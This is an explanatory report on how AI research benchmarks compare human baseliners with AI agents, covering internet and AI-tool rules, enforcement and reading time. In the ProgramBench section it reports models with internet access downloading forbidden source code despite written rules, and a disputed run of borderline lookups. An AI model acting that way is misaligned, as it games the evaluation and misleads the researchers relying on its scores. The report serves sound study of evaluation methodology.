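# Internet access and documentation rules when people and AI agents are compared on research and development benchmarks

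## How benchmarks compare people with AI agents on research tasks

A research and development benchmark is a fixed set of technical tasks, each with written instructions and a scoring procedure, that measures how well an AI system does the work of an engineer or a scientist. Most tasks come from machine learning and software, such as speeding up a program, repairing a damaged model, or rebuilding the experiments in a published paper. In some benchmarks, paid human experts also attempt the same tasks, and the AI system's score is reported relative to theirs.

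Such a score is mainly used to judge how close AI systems are to automating AI research. Neev Parikh works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024, he said that a model that is very good at AI research can probably help to improve itself, and that this feedback could quickly raise its abilities in other areas, so skill at research serves as an early warning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that cover such capabilities, and Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) proposed their benchmark, *PaperBench*, as a measure for all three.

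Forecasts also use these scores. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched expert results with less than half the computing. When they put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues. The human data in that calculation comes from 24 experts on eight tasks, so the conditions those experts worked under matter a good deal.

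### One task, from files to score

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define each task in one of METR's suites by its instructions, its starter resources (typically code, data and documentation) and an algorithm that computes the score. Optimize a Kernel, a task from another METR suite, has the same three parts. A kernel here is a small low-level program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and a fast one uses memory in a way that suits the hardware. The instructions ask for a kernel that computes the prefix sum of a function, which is a running total of its values along a list of inputs.

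The participant receives a working kernel and tries to make it faster, in any programming language. Tests compare the new kernel's output with that of a simple, slow version to check that it is still correct. The scoring program then times the new kernel on a hundred billion random inputs and takes the logarithm of the time. Human and AI participants can check their scores as they work.

To make tasks comparable, METR rescales each raw score so that the starting code gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. The task's designer writes the reference solution, usually over several days. Parikh agreed that the scale between the two points is roughly linear, which for logged times gives

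$$\text{score} = \frac{\log t_{\text{start}} - \log t}{\log t_{\text{start}} - \log t_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $t$ is the participant's running time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting code takes 16 seconds and the reference takes 1. A kernel that runs in 4 seconds then scores 0.5, and one that runs in 2 seconds scores 0.75, since each halving is worth the same. Scores above 1 are possible. On this task an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview produced the best kernel of any participant in the original study, although a METR staff member later beat it by combining ideas from several solutions.

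### Three benchmarks

The kernel task belongs to RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks that should each take a human expert about eight hours. Other tasks include repairing a language model with a scrambled embedding layer (the part that turns words into numbers) and predicting the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Its designers put realism ahead of difficulty and expected people with a few years of relevant experience to solve most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours.

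PaperBench tests the ability to replicate, from scratch, the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. A language model grades each attempt against a checklist that the paper's authors helped to write. The checklists for all 20 papers contain 8,316 items in total.

METR combines RE-Bench and HCAST with some very short tasks to compute a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The calculation fits the curve

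$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half. Only the ratio of $h$ to $t$ enters the formula, so if every human time were 20% too long, the horizon would come out 20% too long as well. Whatever people do during a task, reading included, therefore becomes part of the ruler for the AI system.

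These baselines are still in use. METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, draws on both suites, though METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly by adding tasks from HCAST, but of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

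### Agents and baseliners

The AI participant in all of these benchmarks is an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line so that it can act on a task over many steps. The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls an agent harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions and outputs in one run.

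A benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Starace and colleagues tried a second scaffold that kept agents from stopping early and prompted them to work step by step. The PaperBench score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their order. These are old models with low scores by current standards, but some sensitivity remains. When METR moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse on the same tasks.

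A baseliner is a person paid to attempt benchmark tasks, and the human baseline is the measured performance of baseliners. METR recruited its RE-Bench baseliners from professional contacts, graduate students and its own job applicants, and most did a single task chosen to fit their background. PaperBench used eight baseliners who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning.

"Human baseline" can refer to different statistics. For RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For HCAST, they used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only. PaperBench kept the best of three attempts at each paper, and TasteVal also keeps the best. An agent could score above the average expert but below the best of three attempts.

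The records also differ. METR recorded the screens and audio of its HCAST baseliners, but Parikh said that it did not record people on RE-Bench, partly because some might have been uncomfortable and partly because the recordings would have been hard to set up. The remaining record of their work is a log of scores and some notes. Anyone can use an RE-Bench agent's transcript to count the web pages it opened, but there is much less evidence of how many pages the people in the study opened.

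### Hours or dollars

A comparison needs some resource that both sides get in equal amounts. RE-Bench gives people and agents the same budget of eight hours of working time per attempt. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR chose time over money mostly because it is simpler. A fair budget in dollars would have to let each side divide its spending between labour (wages for a person, model fees for an agent) and computing, since the sensible split differs between people and agents. Testing many splits with human experts would take a great deal of their time, because each attempt takes most of a working day.

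An eight-hour agent run on RE-Bench cost $123 on average in model fees, while a person's attempt cost $855 in pay. The same money would therefore have bought about seven agent runs for each human attempt, not counting the cost of the extra GPU time. Agents can benefit from repeated attempts on tasks like these because they can use the score to pick the best one. Parikh reported that the agents of late 2024 did much better with sixteen fresh half-hour attempts than with one continuous eight-hour run.

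The gap in cost has since widened, at least on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn give people and models the same 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of elapsed time, with no separate limit on how much text the model generates. Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at about one thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models might do substantially better if as much money were spent on their attempts as on the human ones. A comparison at equal time can therefore understate what an agent would achieve at equal cost.

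When people and agents are given the same amount of time, reading documentation uses more of a person's budget than an agent's. A person who spends an hour reading a manual uses an eighth of an RE-Bench attempt. An agent reads the same text much faster, and the main cost of its reading is model fees, which a time budget does not include.

### Four meanings of "the same conditions"

Studies often state that people and agents worked under the same conditions, or similar ones. The phrase can refer to at least four things.

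The first thing to match is the hardware and files each side uses. METR's human baseliners and AI agents worked on the same software platform. PaperBench gave both sides the paper to replicate, a page of clarifications, one GPU and nearly identical instructions. Even these conditions are hard to match exactly. Four of the human attempts on PaperBench ran on a faster GPU because the usual type was in short supply.

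Two identical machines may differ in whether they can reach the internet. A benchmark that allows internet access may still restrict sources and tools, for example by banning AI assistants or, as PaperBench does, by forbidding certain websites. People also have prior knowledge from education and work, and models have it from training.

Parikh covered the first three when he said that METR wanted to give both sides "the same exact environment and the same exact rules". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a general method for comparing AI systems with people, names the task instructions, the response format and access to external tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where participants build AI agents for a simulated business user, matched its people to the agent "as closely as practicable". Yet it let them use a coding assistant that ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent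 they were compared with. Readers can learn little from such wording alone about how similar the conditions were.

Prior knowledge can differ widely even when everything else matches. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the staff who maintained the repository and outside contractors from the pool of baseliners. One problem was a data pipeline that stopped with a missing-file error. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes got full marks. Across the problems with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Giving both groups the same files, internet connection and rules would not have removed that difference, because much of it came from what the maintainers already knew.

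The agents in that experiment lacked different knowledge from the contractors. Contractors asked questions like "what is DVC?", about a tool the repository used. The models, all from 2024, consistently knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. A web search helps a contractor with such a question, though it takes some minutes. It helps a model much less, because the model already knows the answer. Neither could search the web for what a maintainer remembers about earlier bugs.

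Preparation before the task can narrow the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field and writing a short literature review before the task began. During that time the experts had only a high-level summary of the upcoming problem, and none of the reading counted against their budget.

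## What the rules let each side use

In an open condition, a participant, whether a person or an AI agent, can use the internet during the task. In a closed condition, the participant has only the files that the benchmark's designers supplied, which may include a manual to consult. HCAST, RE-Bench and PaperBench all let people use the internet, but they differ in which sites and tools they forbid and in how anyone would notice a breach.

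### METR's two sets of rules

METR drew its HCAST and RE-Bench baseliners from the same pool, but it banned AI tools on HCAST and allowed them on RE-Bench.

Kwa and colleagues report that people working on HCAST tasks used the same environment as the agents, and that METR used recordings of their screens and audio to check for cheating. The detailed rules were in an instruction document for baseliners. The following account is second-hand, from an online forum comment that quoted the document at some length.

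According to that quotation, people connected to METR's server over SSH, a standard way to control a remote computer. They could use any tools that worked with this setup, except for AI tools such as ChatGPT, online services that require an account, and Wolfram Alpha, a website that answers mathematical questions. Google did not count as an AI tool. People could also connect their own code editor and its add-ons, as long as the add-ons did not solve the task for them, so they could use a linter, which flags likely errors in code, but not GitHub Copilot, which writes code.

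The document also said people could always search the internet for information, even on tasks whose instructions forbid internet use. The set-up helps explain this exception, because a person who connects over SSH still has a browser on their own computer, outside the task environment. Even if METR had cut off its server from the internet, the person could still have searched.

It is less clear whether agents had an internet connection on the tasks that forbid its use, even though they shared an environment with people. They presumably had one for at least part of HCAST, because some tasks need the web, such as a one-minute task to find simple facts on Wikipedia. Either way, an agent that followed its instructions would have stayed offline on the tasks that forbid internet use, so it could not have looked up a forgotten command as a person could.

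This difference probably makes agents look slightly worse than they are. People tend to search when they expect it to save time, so lookups should shorten the human completion times, which in turn shortens the agents' measured time horizons. The size of the effect depends on how many HCAST tasks forbid internet access and how much people searched during those tasks.

METR's payment scheme gave baseliners some incentive to break the ban on AI use. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners, and an AI assistant would have helped with both.

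RE-Bench offered similar incentives within its eight-hour limit but let people use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have biased the human scores upwards. The average of those scores sets the threshold for counting an agent's run as a success in the time horizon calculation. If AI tools raised the threshold, agents had fewer successes and shorter horizons than they would have had against unassisted people. People in the original study had only the assistants of 2024, so the bias is probably smaller than the same rule would produce today.

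METR's time horizon therefore combines human times measured with AI tools and human times measured without them. If AI tools let people work 25% faster, to use an invented figure, a RE-Bench task labeled as eight hours would take ten hours without them. Only seven of the 170 tasks in the original suite come from RE-Bench, but they are among the longest, and there is little other human data for tasks of that length.

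AI assistants such as ChatGPT run online, so people on RE-Bench must have had an open internet connection. According to Parikh, agents worked under the same rules.

### Open web, forbidden answers

PaperBench lets both people and agents use the internet, except for blacklisted websites. Each of its 20 papers has a blacklist that contains the authors' code repository and any other online replications of the paper. Starace and colleagues forbid these sites because a participant who downloaded the original code would skip most of the task.

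Each paper comes with an addendum, a page of clarifications that includes input from the paper's original authors and lists which parts of the paper are out of scope. Participants can't see the grading checklist, so they have to work out from the paper what to replicate. The instructions for people included some extra details about the work expected of them and how to set up their machines.

On PaperBench, the agents' and people's tools were less alike. The agents had a command line, a way to run Python code, a web browser and a reader for long files. They also had an account key for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, since some papers involve experiments on those models. Starace and colleagues let people work however they liked and explicitly allowed ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human baseline, like RE-Bench's, measures people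 who could get help from AI.

To enforce the blacklists, a program searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and passed matches to human reviewers, who found breaches in 10 of 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero. This check requires a log of everything the agent did. The human participants kept timesheets, which show hours worked but not websites visited, so enforcing the same rule for them seems to have relied largely on trust.

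The time limits also differed. People worked part-time for up to four weeks, though only the best of the three participants on each paper continued after the first week. Overnight experiment runs counted towards a person's total hours. Agents had 12 hours, except in one set of 36-hour runs with OpenAI's o1 that Starace and colleagues made for the comparison with people. Four human attempts ran on a faster GPU and may have gone somewhat faster, but Starace and colleagues expect no significant gain in score because every submission had to run again on the standard GPU before grading.

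Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took the human results in *MLE-bench* from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, instead of recruiting baseliners. Agents attempt 75 past competitions, and an agent wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the final leaderboard. The entrants on those leaderboards had competed before the benchmark existed, under the rules of each competition, so Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues could neither restrict nor observe what the entrants looked up.

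MLE-bench lets developers decide whether their agents have internet access. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report that choice, along with the agent's hardware, its running time and any competition solutions in its prompt. Their paper describes MLE-bench as an "offline" competition environment, but the word seems to mean that the competitions run and are graded locally instead of on Kaggle's website. Two published MLE-bench scores may therefore come from agents with different internet access, and readers have to check the report that accompanies each score.

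With or without internet access, agents may not view other people's solutions, many of which are on Kaggle or GitHub. They also may not write predictions from their own knowledge, since the task is to train a model that makes the predictions. A language model checks the agent's logs for breaches of these rules and for calls to another AI model for help. A plagiarism detector then compares the agent's code with 50 of the top public notebooks for the competition, and a similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt.

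In the original experiments, all the log reader's alarms were false. For example, it flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, and human reviewers cleared every one. The plagiarism detector found nothing above its threshold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to detect an agent that reuses a winning solution's general strategy without copying its code.

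The other conditions on MLE-bench favour people in some ways and agents in others:

- Agents had 24 hours for each competition, while Kaggle entrants often have weeks or months.
- Many Kaggle competitions let entrants submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. Agents could check only that their file was valid.
- Agents had one GPU with 24 GB of memory. Kaggle offers its users a free GPU with 16 GB, but many entrants also use their own hardware.
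- Agents could use newer methods than the entrants in older competitions had.

Chan and colleagues measured how two of these differences, hardware and time, affected an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Changing the number of GPUs made little difference. The agent won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the researchers found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read by hand. Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours had a larger effect, raising the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 8.7% to 11.8%. GPT-4o is weak by current standards, and newer agents may gain more from extra hardware and time.

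### One benchmark fully open, another fully closed

Two benchmarks from 2026 take opposite positions on internet access. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a scientific paper and a direction for further research, and asks it to carry out the research and write a follow-up paper. The original papers' authors supplied the 15 directions, and nearly all of them are scientists with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. Agents also receive the original paper's code and data, and a specification that states every condition the follow-up must meet. This is more than PaperBench gives its participants, who never see the grading checklist.

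Lee and colleagues do not restrict internet access, arguing that searching the literature and technical documentation is an essential part of research. The scientists who proposed the research directions also know of no published work that already carries them out, so there is no known answer online for an agent to copy.

They contrast this choice with benchmarks that they say prohibit internet access, citing SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in public software projects, and ProgramBench. ProgramBench's documentation confirms its ban. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a working program and its user documentation, and must write new source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. All 200 programs come from public GitHub repositories, so an agent with internet access could download the complete answer.

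ProgramBench enforces its internet ban by running the agent in a container, an isolated software environment, that has no network connection. The agent can run the original program but cannot read the program's file, so it cannot work backwards from the file to the code. The supplied documentation explains how to use the program, and the agent can learn the rest by running it with different inputs. The agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps.

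Yang and colleagues first allowed open internet access, with written rules against cheating. They abandoned this approach partly because models downloaded the source code anyway, and partly because it was hard to define exactly what the rules allowed. In one run with internet access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rebuilding a program written in Rust and fetched pages about the program's own published package from a public documentation site. Nine AI judges reviewed the run for cheating. Four counted the documentation as a source code lookup, and five thought it was closer to reading a reference manual.

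In another run, the same model read the source code of third-party libraries that the original program used, copies of which were already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Yang and colleagues also saw models hesitate in their reasoning over whether an action was allowed. A human baseliner would have similar trouble with a rule that allows documentation but forbids solutions, because documentation can explain a lot about how a package works.

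Neither benchmark has people attempt its tasks. In *Into the Unknown*, people supply the standard that an agent's paper must meet, and no agent has fully met it yet. Yang and colleagues could not impose ProgramBench's closed condition on a human baseline in the same way, because a container without a network keeps an agent offline but does not stop a person from using a phone.

### The rules side by side

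The table collects these rules from Kwa and colleagues, Starace and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues. The HCAST entries on web search and AI tools also rely on the forum quotation, and the RE-Bench entries also rely on Parikh's description.

| Benchmark | Network for people | Network for agents | Supplied documents | AI tools for people | Time | Hardware | Enforcement |
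|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Open, even where the task forbids it | Open on some tasks; unclear where the task forbids it | Instructions; usually code, data and documentation | Banned | People: paid for up to 8 hours. Agents: a usage limit | Same environment | Review of screen and audio recordings |
| RE-Bench | Open | Same rules as people | Instructions and starting code | Allowed | 8 hours for both | Same environment | No recordings of people; agent transcripts |
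| PaperBench | Open, except blacklisted sites | Open, except blacklisted sites | Paper, addendum, instructions | Allowed | People: up to 4 weeks part-time. Agents: 12 hours, or 36 in the comparison runs | One A10 GPU; a faster A100 in four human attempts | Search of agent logs, then human review |
| MLE-bench | Set by each Kaggle competition | Left to the developer, who should report it | Competition description and data | Set by each Kaggle competition | People: often weeks or months. Agents: 24 hours | People: Kaggle's free GPU or their own. Agents: one A10 GPU | AI review of agent logs; plagiarism detector |
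| *Into the Unknown* | No human attempts | Open | Paper, code, data, full list of conditions | No human attempts | No limit; up to five rounds of work | Eight H200 GPUs for six problems; processors only for nine | No network rule to enforce |
| ProgramBench | No human attempts | Closed | Program and its user documentation | No human attempts | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 20 processors, 60 GB of memory | Container without a network |

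HCAST is the only benchmark in the table that lets people use the web but not AI. This combination is meant to measure what a skilled person can do with ordinary reference material, and it is the hardest to maintain.

### Web search that returns AI answers

The HCAST instructions distinguish tools by product, allowing Google and forbidding ChatGPT. But Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes, shown with the ordinary results. A baseliner who follows the rule exactly can still read an AI system's answer to their question.

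*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) provides some evidence of how often this happens. Researchers typed the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts into Google by hand. An AI Overview appeared for 285 (57%) of the 500 titles from ordinary posts and for 38% of the 500 titles from posts with adult content. The researchers were studying which sources the summaries cite, so the rate is a by-product of their study. Reddit titles also differ from the error messages and function names that a programmer would search for, so the rate for technical searches could be higher or lower.

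Even a much lower rate would expose most baseliners. Suppose that only one technical search in five produced an AI answer, and that each search were independent of the others. A person who made ten searches during a task would then have a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

of seeing at least one. At the 57% rate, five searches would be enough to take the chance above 98%.

An AI answer on a search page is less useful than a coding assistant because it cannot see the task's files or run code, and it responds only to what the person types. It would help most with general questions like the contractors' "what is DVC?", where a one-paragraph answer may replace several minutes of reading. It would probably shorten human baseline times on tasks where people lack some general knowledge, and have little effect on tasks where the difficulty lies in the supplied code.

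This also makes baselines from different years harder to compare. If METR repeated its HCAST baselines today with the same instructions, people would probably get more help from AI than the first group did. A benchmark that combines old and new human times could then rate two equally hard tasks differently because people attempted them in different years.

The same type of rule appears outside research and development. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about everyday images, used six undergraduates for its human baseline. It banned language models and reverse image search but allowed limited text searches to recall a specific fact, such as confirming where a landmark is or clarifying a scientific term, but not to solve the problem directly. A search engine may well answer either request with a paragraph written by a language model, which participants could read without breaking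 any instruction.

One alternative is to allow AI but limit how much people rely on it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online participants could use the internet and AI tools to look for information, but were not allowed to rely only on AI for their answers. This rule avoids the problem of AI answers in search results, but it is even harder to enforce. The study excluded four people who failed attention checks, which were simple factual questions and instructions to follow, but a participant who copied every question into a chatbot could probably have passed them.

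### Enforcing a ban on AI tools

It is hard to say how many people use AI after being told not to. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 human attempts and kept 286. They excluded the other roughly 174 because the attempts failed, were at tasks outside their selection, or had other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They therefore caught some people using AI, but they do not count these cases separately, and the share of excluded attempts that involved AI could be small or substantial. Any count from the recordings would include only the people whom a reviewer noticed.

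Outside research and development, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) comes closer to measuring compliance. Its 161 participants wrote comments on advice about well-being and were told not to use external tools. Most said they used language models regularly or occasionally in their own lives. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and an AI-text detector they later ran on the comments indicated very low rates of AI-written text. They note that such detectors can be unreliable, so the result is weak evidence that people complied. A detector also works only on prose, and it could miss ideas that a person took from a chatbot and put in their own words.

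Other studies try to make using AI inconvenient. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), the interface for a negotiation exercise blocked copying, cutting, pasting, dragging text and the right-click menu on every task screen. These functions worked only on the screens for written responses, where the software logged any paste into an answer field and its length in characters. Participants could still retype a question into a chatbot on another screen.

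*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) adds a check on how people type. Some participants wrote a story without AI, as a human baseline for those who had it. They had to work in full-screen mode and could not paste text into the story. The researchers then looked for the pauses and revisions of someone composing as they go, which a person copying from another screen would show less of. One participant barely paused or revised. The researchers could not tell whether this person was copying from an AI tool or was a very confident writer, so they paid the participant but excluded that person's data.

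Screening in that study also harmed some honest participants. A handful who had made a good effort were banned from the platform, and the researchers had to review their complaints and pay them individually. The researchers concede that their checks would miss someone who used an AI tool on a second device and typed its text with realistic pauses.

Few of these methods would work for programming tasks that last hours. A programmer needs to paste error messages into a search engine and code from one file into another, so a benchmark cannot block the clipboard. Full-screen mode would prevent the web searches that the rules allow. Typing patterns reveal little about code because ordinary editors complete words and lines automatically. HCAST let people use their own editors.

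Screen recording, which METR used for HCAST, interferes less with the work. It shows the reviewer every window that a person opens on the recorded computer, including a chatbot in the browser. It does not show a phone or a second computer, although the audio might occasionally reveal one. Recordings also take a long time to review. The human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study total 2,529 hours. METR did not record people on RE-Bench, but watching the rest in full would still take a reviewer many months.

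Unlike a blocked clipboard or a text detector, recordings also show what appeared on the search pages, so a reviewer could count how often a baseliner who followed every rule still received an answer from an AI system.

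## How much of the human's time goes on reading

METR's screen recordings are the most direct evidence of how people spend their time on benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues annotated 50 of them and found that, on tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer correctly.

The baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (reaching a program on one computer through a connection to another). Experienced professionals often know that a technique like this exists but have forgotten the exact command. METR designed the tasks to need relatively little background, so the share may well be higher in ordinary work on an unfamiliar project.

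The two figures can't be meaningfully added together, because the range for instructions comes from short tasks and the figure for recall is not limited to them. Orientation time is strictly the reading people do before productive work begins, but people often look up a forgotten command halfway through a task. The sample is also small, at fifty recordings, and includes none from RE-Bench because METR did not record people there.

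Reading the instructions takes roughly the same time for easy and hard tasks, because a harder task does not necessarily have longer instructions. Four minutes of reading is 40% of a ten-minute task but less than 1% of an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may make their times for short tasks hard to interpret.

METR used a purpose-built web app to time staff on its shortest tasks, 66 software questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. The human times in METR's suite therefore exclude time spent reading general instructions for tasks under a minute and include it for longer ones.

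### Learning an unfamiliar codebase

Instructions are a small part of the reading when the task is a repair inside a large codebase. For example, a missing-file error in METR's repository took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. If the fix itself takes about 5 minutes, the contractor spent up to 76 minutes, or 94% of the total, on something else.

Issue 8, another problem in the same study, was harder. The existing code used bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty in a result by resampling the data many times, but it did not reweight the runs it sampled. A maintainer fixed this in 20 minutes and got full marks. A contractor took 113 minutes, about five and a half times as long, and scored 0.25, which meant that the code still needed minor changes before the maintainers could accept it. By the same subtraction, up to 93 of the contractor's minutes (82%) went on something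 other than the fix. The ratio of their times understates the gap, since the contractor's fix was unfinished.

These percentages are upper bounds on reading time, because the contractors may also have tried approaches that failed, or taken more care because they did not know what their changes might break. The sample is also tiny, with times from both groups for only four issues. The largest ratio came from the simplest job, writing comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The contractor probably spent most of the extra time understanding the code well enough to comment on it.

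The agents in the study did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024. The agents failed the comment-writing task in all of about 30 attempts. On the missing-file error, o1 averaged 0.875 and GPT-4o 0.35, and no agent scored above zero on Issue 8. At the time, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have succeeded easily on two tasks that took maintainers five minutes. Its one good result and one failure are less surprising given that the same tasks took contractors 81 and 93 minutes. Current models would do far better on all of these issues, but that does not change how long the contractors took compared with the maintainers.

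### Slow starts on longer tasks

For tasks that last many hours, the main evidence is how scores rise over time. Starace and colleagues graded people's PaperBench attempts at several points as they worked, and graded o1's longest runs after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

On four papers, o1 led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. One human attempt ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%.

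Human scores on PaperBench rose slowly in the first hours, "perhaps as humans spend time digesting the paper", as Starace and colleagues put it. This explanation is uncertain because people's timesheets recorded hours, not activities. PaperBench awards points for code and results, so a person who spends three hours setting up a machine scores the same as one who spends them reading. The hours also include experiments that ran unattended, so people may not have been working for part of the time before they took the lead.

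Parikh offered the same explanation for RE-Bench with more confidence. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people make little progress in the first two hours. He thought they spent most of that time understanding the problem and researching common approaches. Agents would write a first solution within about three minutes and make some progress within 15. He thought the reading helped people make larger gains later, because they understood the problem and the code. The agents often got stuck repeating their first approach.

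There are no recordings, so this account rests on the score curves and staff impressions. The task design gives it some support, because METR included some easy improvements to let participants score above zero early on. People who had almost nothing to show after two hours were probably not trying to score yet.

The human participants knew they had eight hours. Parikh explained that METR can treat the first two hours of an eight-hour human attempt as a two-hour attempt. A person with only two hours would probably have read less and started sooner. The early part of the human curve shows how people pace a full day's work, and it may be well below what they could achieve with a two-hour limit.

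The agent results in both comparisons are out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of results drawn from METR's published run logs, lists success rates of 7% for o1, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pass mark is the average human score, so the best agents of early 2026 almost always matched the average baseliner's full day of work, including whatever that person gained from two hours of reading.

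Scores on some RE-Bench tasks rose abruptly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists four tasks on which Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. These tasks are public, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained Opus 4.6 on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is especially strong at optimisation problems of this type. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes its whole expanded suite, including RE-Bench, as nearly saturated.

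The pattern that Parikh described, in which agents start fast and people win by the end, no longer holds on RE-Bench against an average expert. This doesn't show whether current agents would also stay ahead on PaperBench, where people had weeks instead of a day.

### When the clock starts

Time spent reading can change whether the person or the agent is ahead when the scores are compared. In an invented example, an agent reaches a score of 0.30 within an hour and stays there, while a person reads for two hours and then gains 0.10 an hour. After four hours, the agent leads by 0.30 to 0.20. If the person had done the same reading before the clock started, they would lead by 0.40 to 0.30 after four hours, and they would have caught up at hour 3 instead of hour 5.

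In general, a person who reads for $r$ hours has a score of $0.10\,(T - r)$ after $T$ hours, for any $T$ greater than $r$, and reaches 0.30 when

$$T = r + 3$$

Each hour of reading therefore makes the person overtake the agent one hour later. Reading changes which of them scores higher only if the time budget is between three and five hours. With a budget of eight hours, the person wins either way, by 0.60 to 0.30 with reading and 0.80 to 0.30 without it.

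The calculation assumes that the person has done the reading at some point. Parikh's remarks suggest that a person who skips it altogether would work more slowly. The last column of the table assumes that such a person gains only 0.05 an hour.

| Hours on the clock | Agent | Person, reading counted | Person, reading done beforehand | Person who never reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
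| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Skipping the reading helps for the first four hours and hurts after that. Over eight hours, two hours of reading is worthwhile as long as the person would otherwise gain less than 0.075 an hour. Subtracting two hours from the person's time keeps the benefit of the reading without counting the time it took. This is reasonable for comparing an agent with an expert who already knows the subject, but it doesn't show how people would do if they skipped the reading.

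The agent in this example resembles those of 2024. An agent that reached 0.90 in its first hour would lead throughout the eight hours whether or not the human's reading time counted. As agents improve on a given benchmark, counting reading time has less effect on who wins. It still affects the time horizon, which is calculated directly from the human times.

### How reading affects the time horizon

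The time horizon formula can be rearranged as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log\frac{h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from the same equation:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

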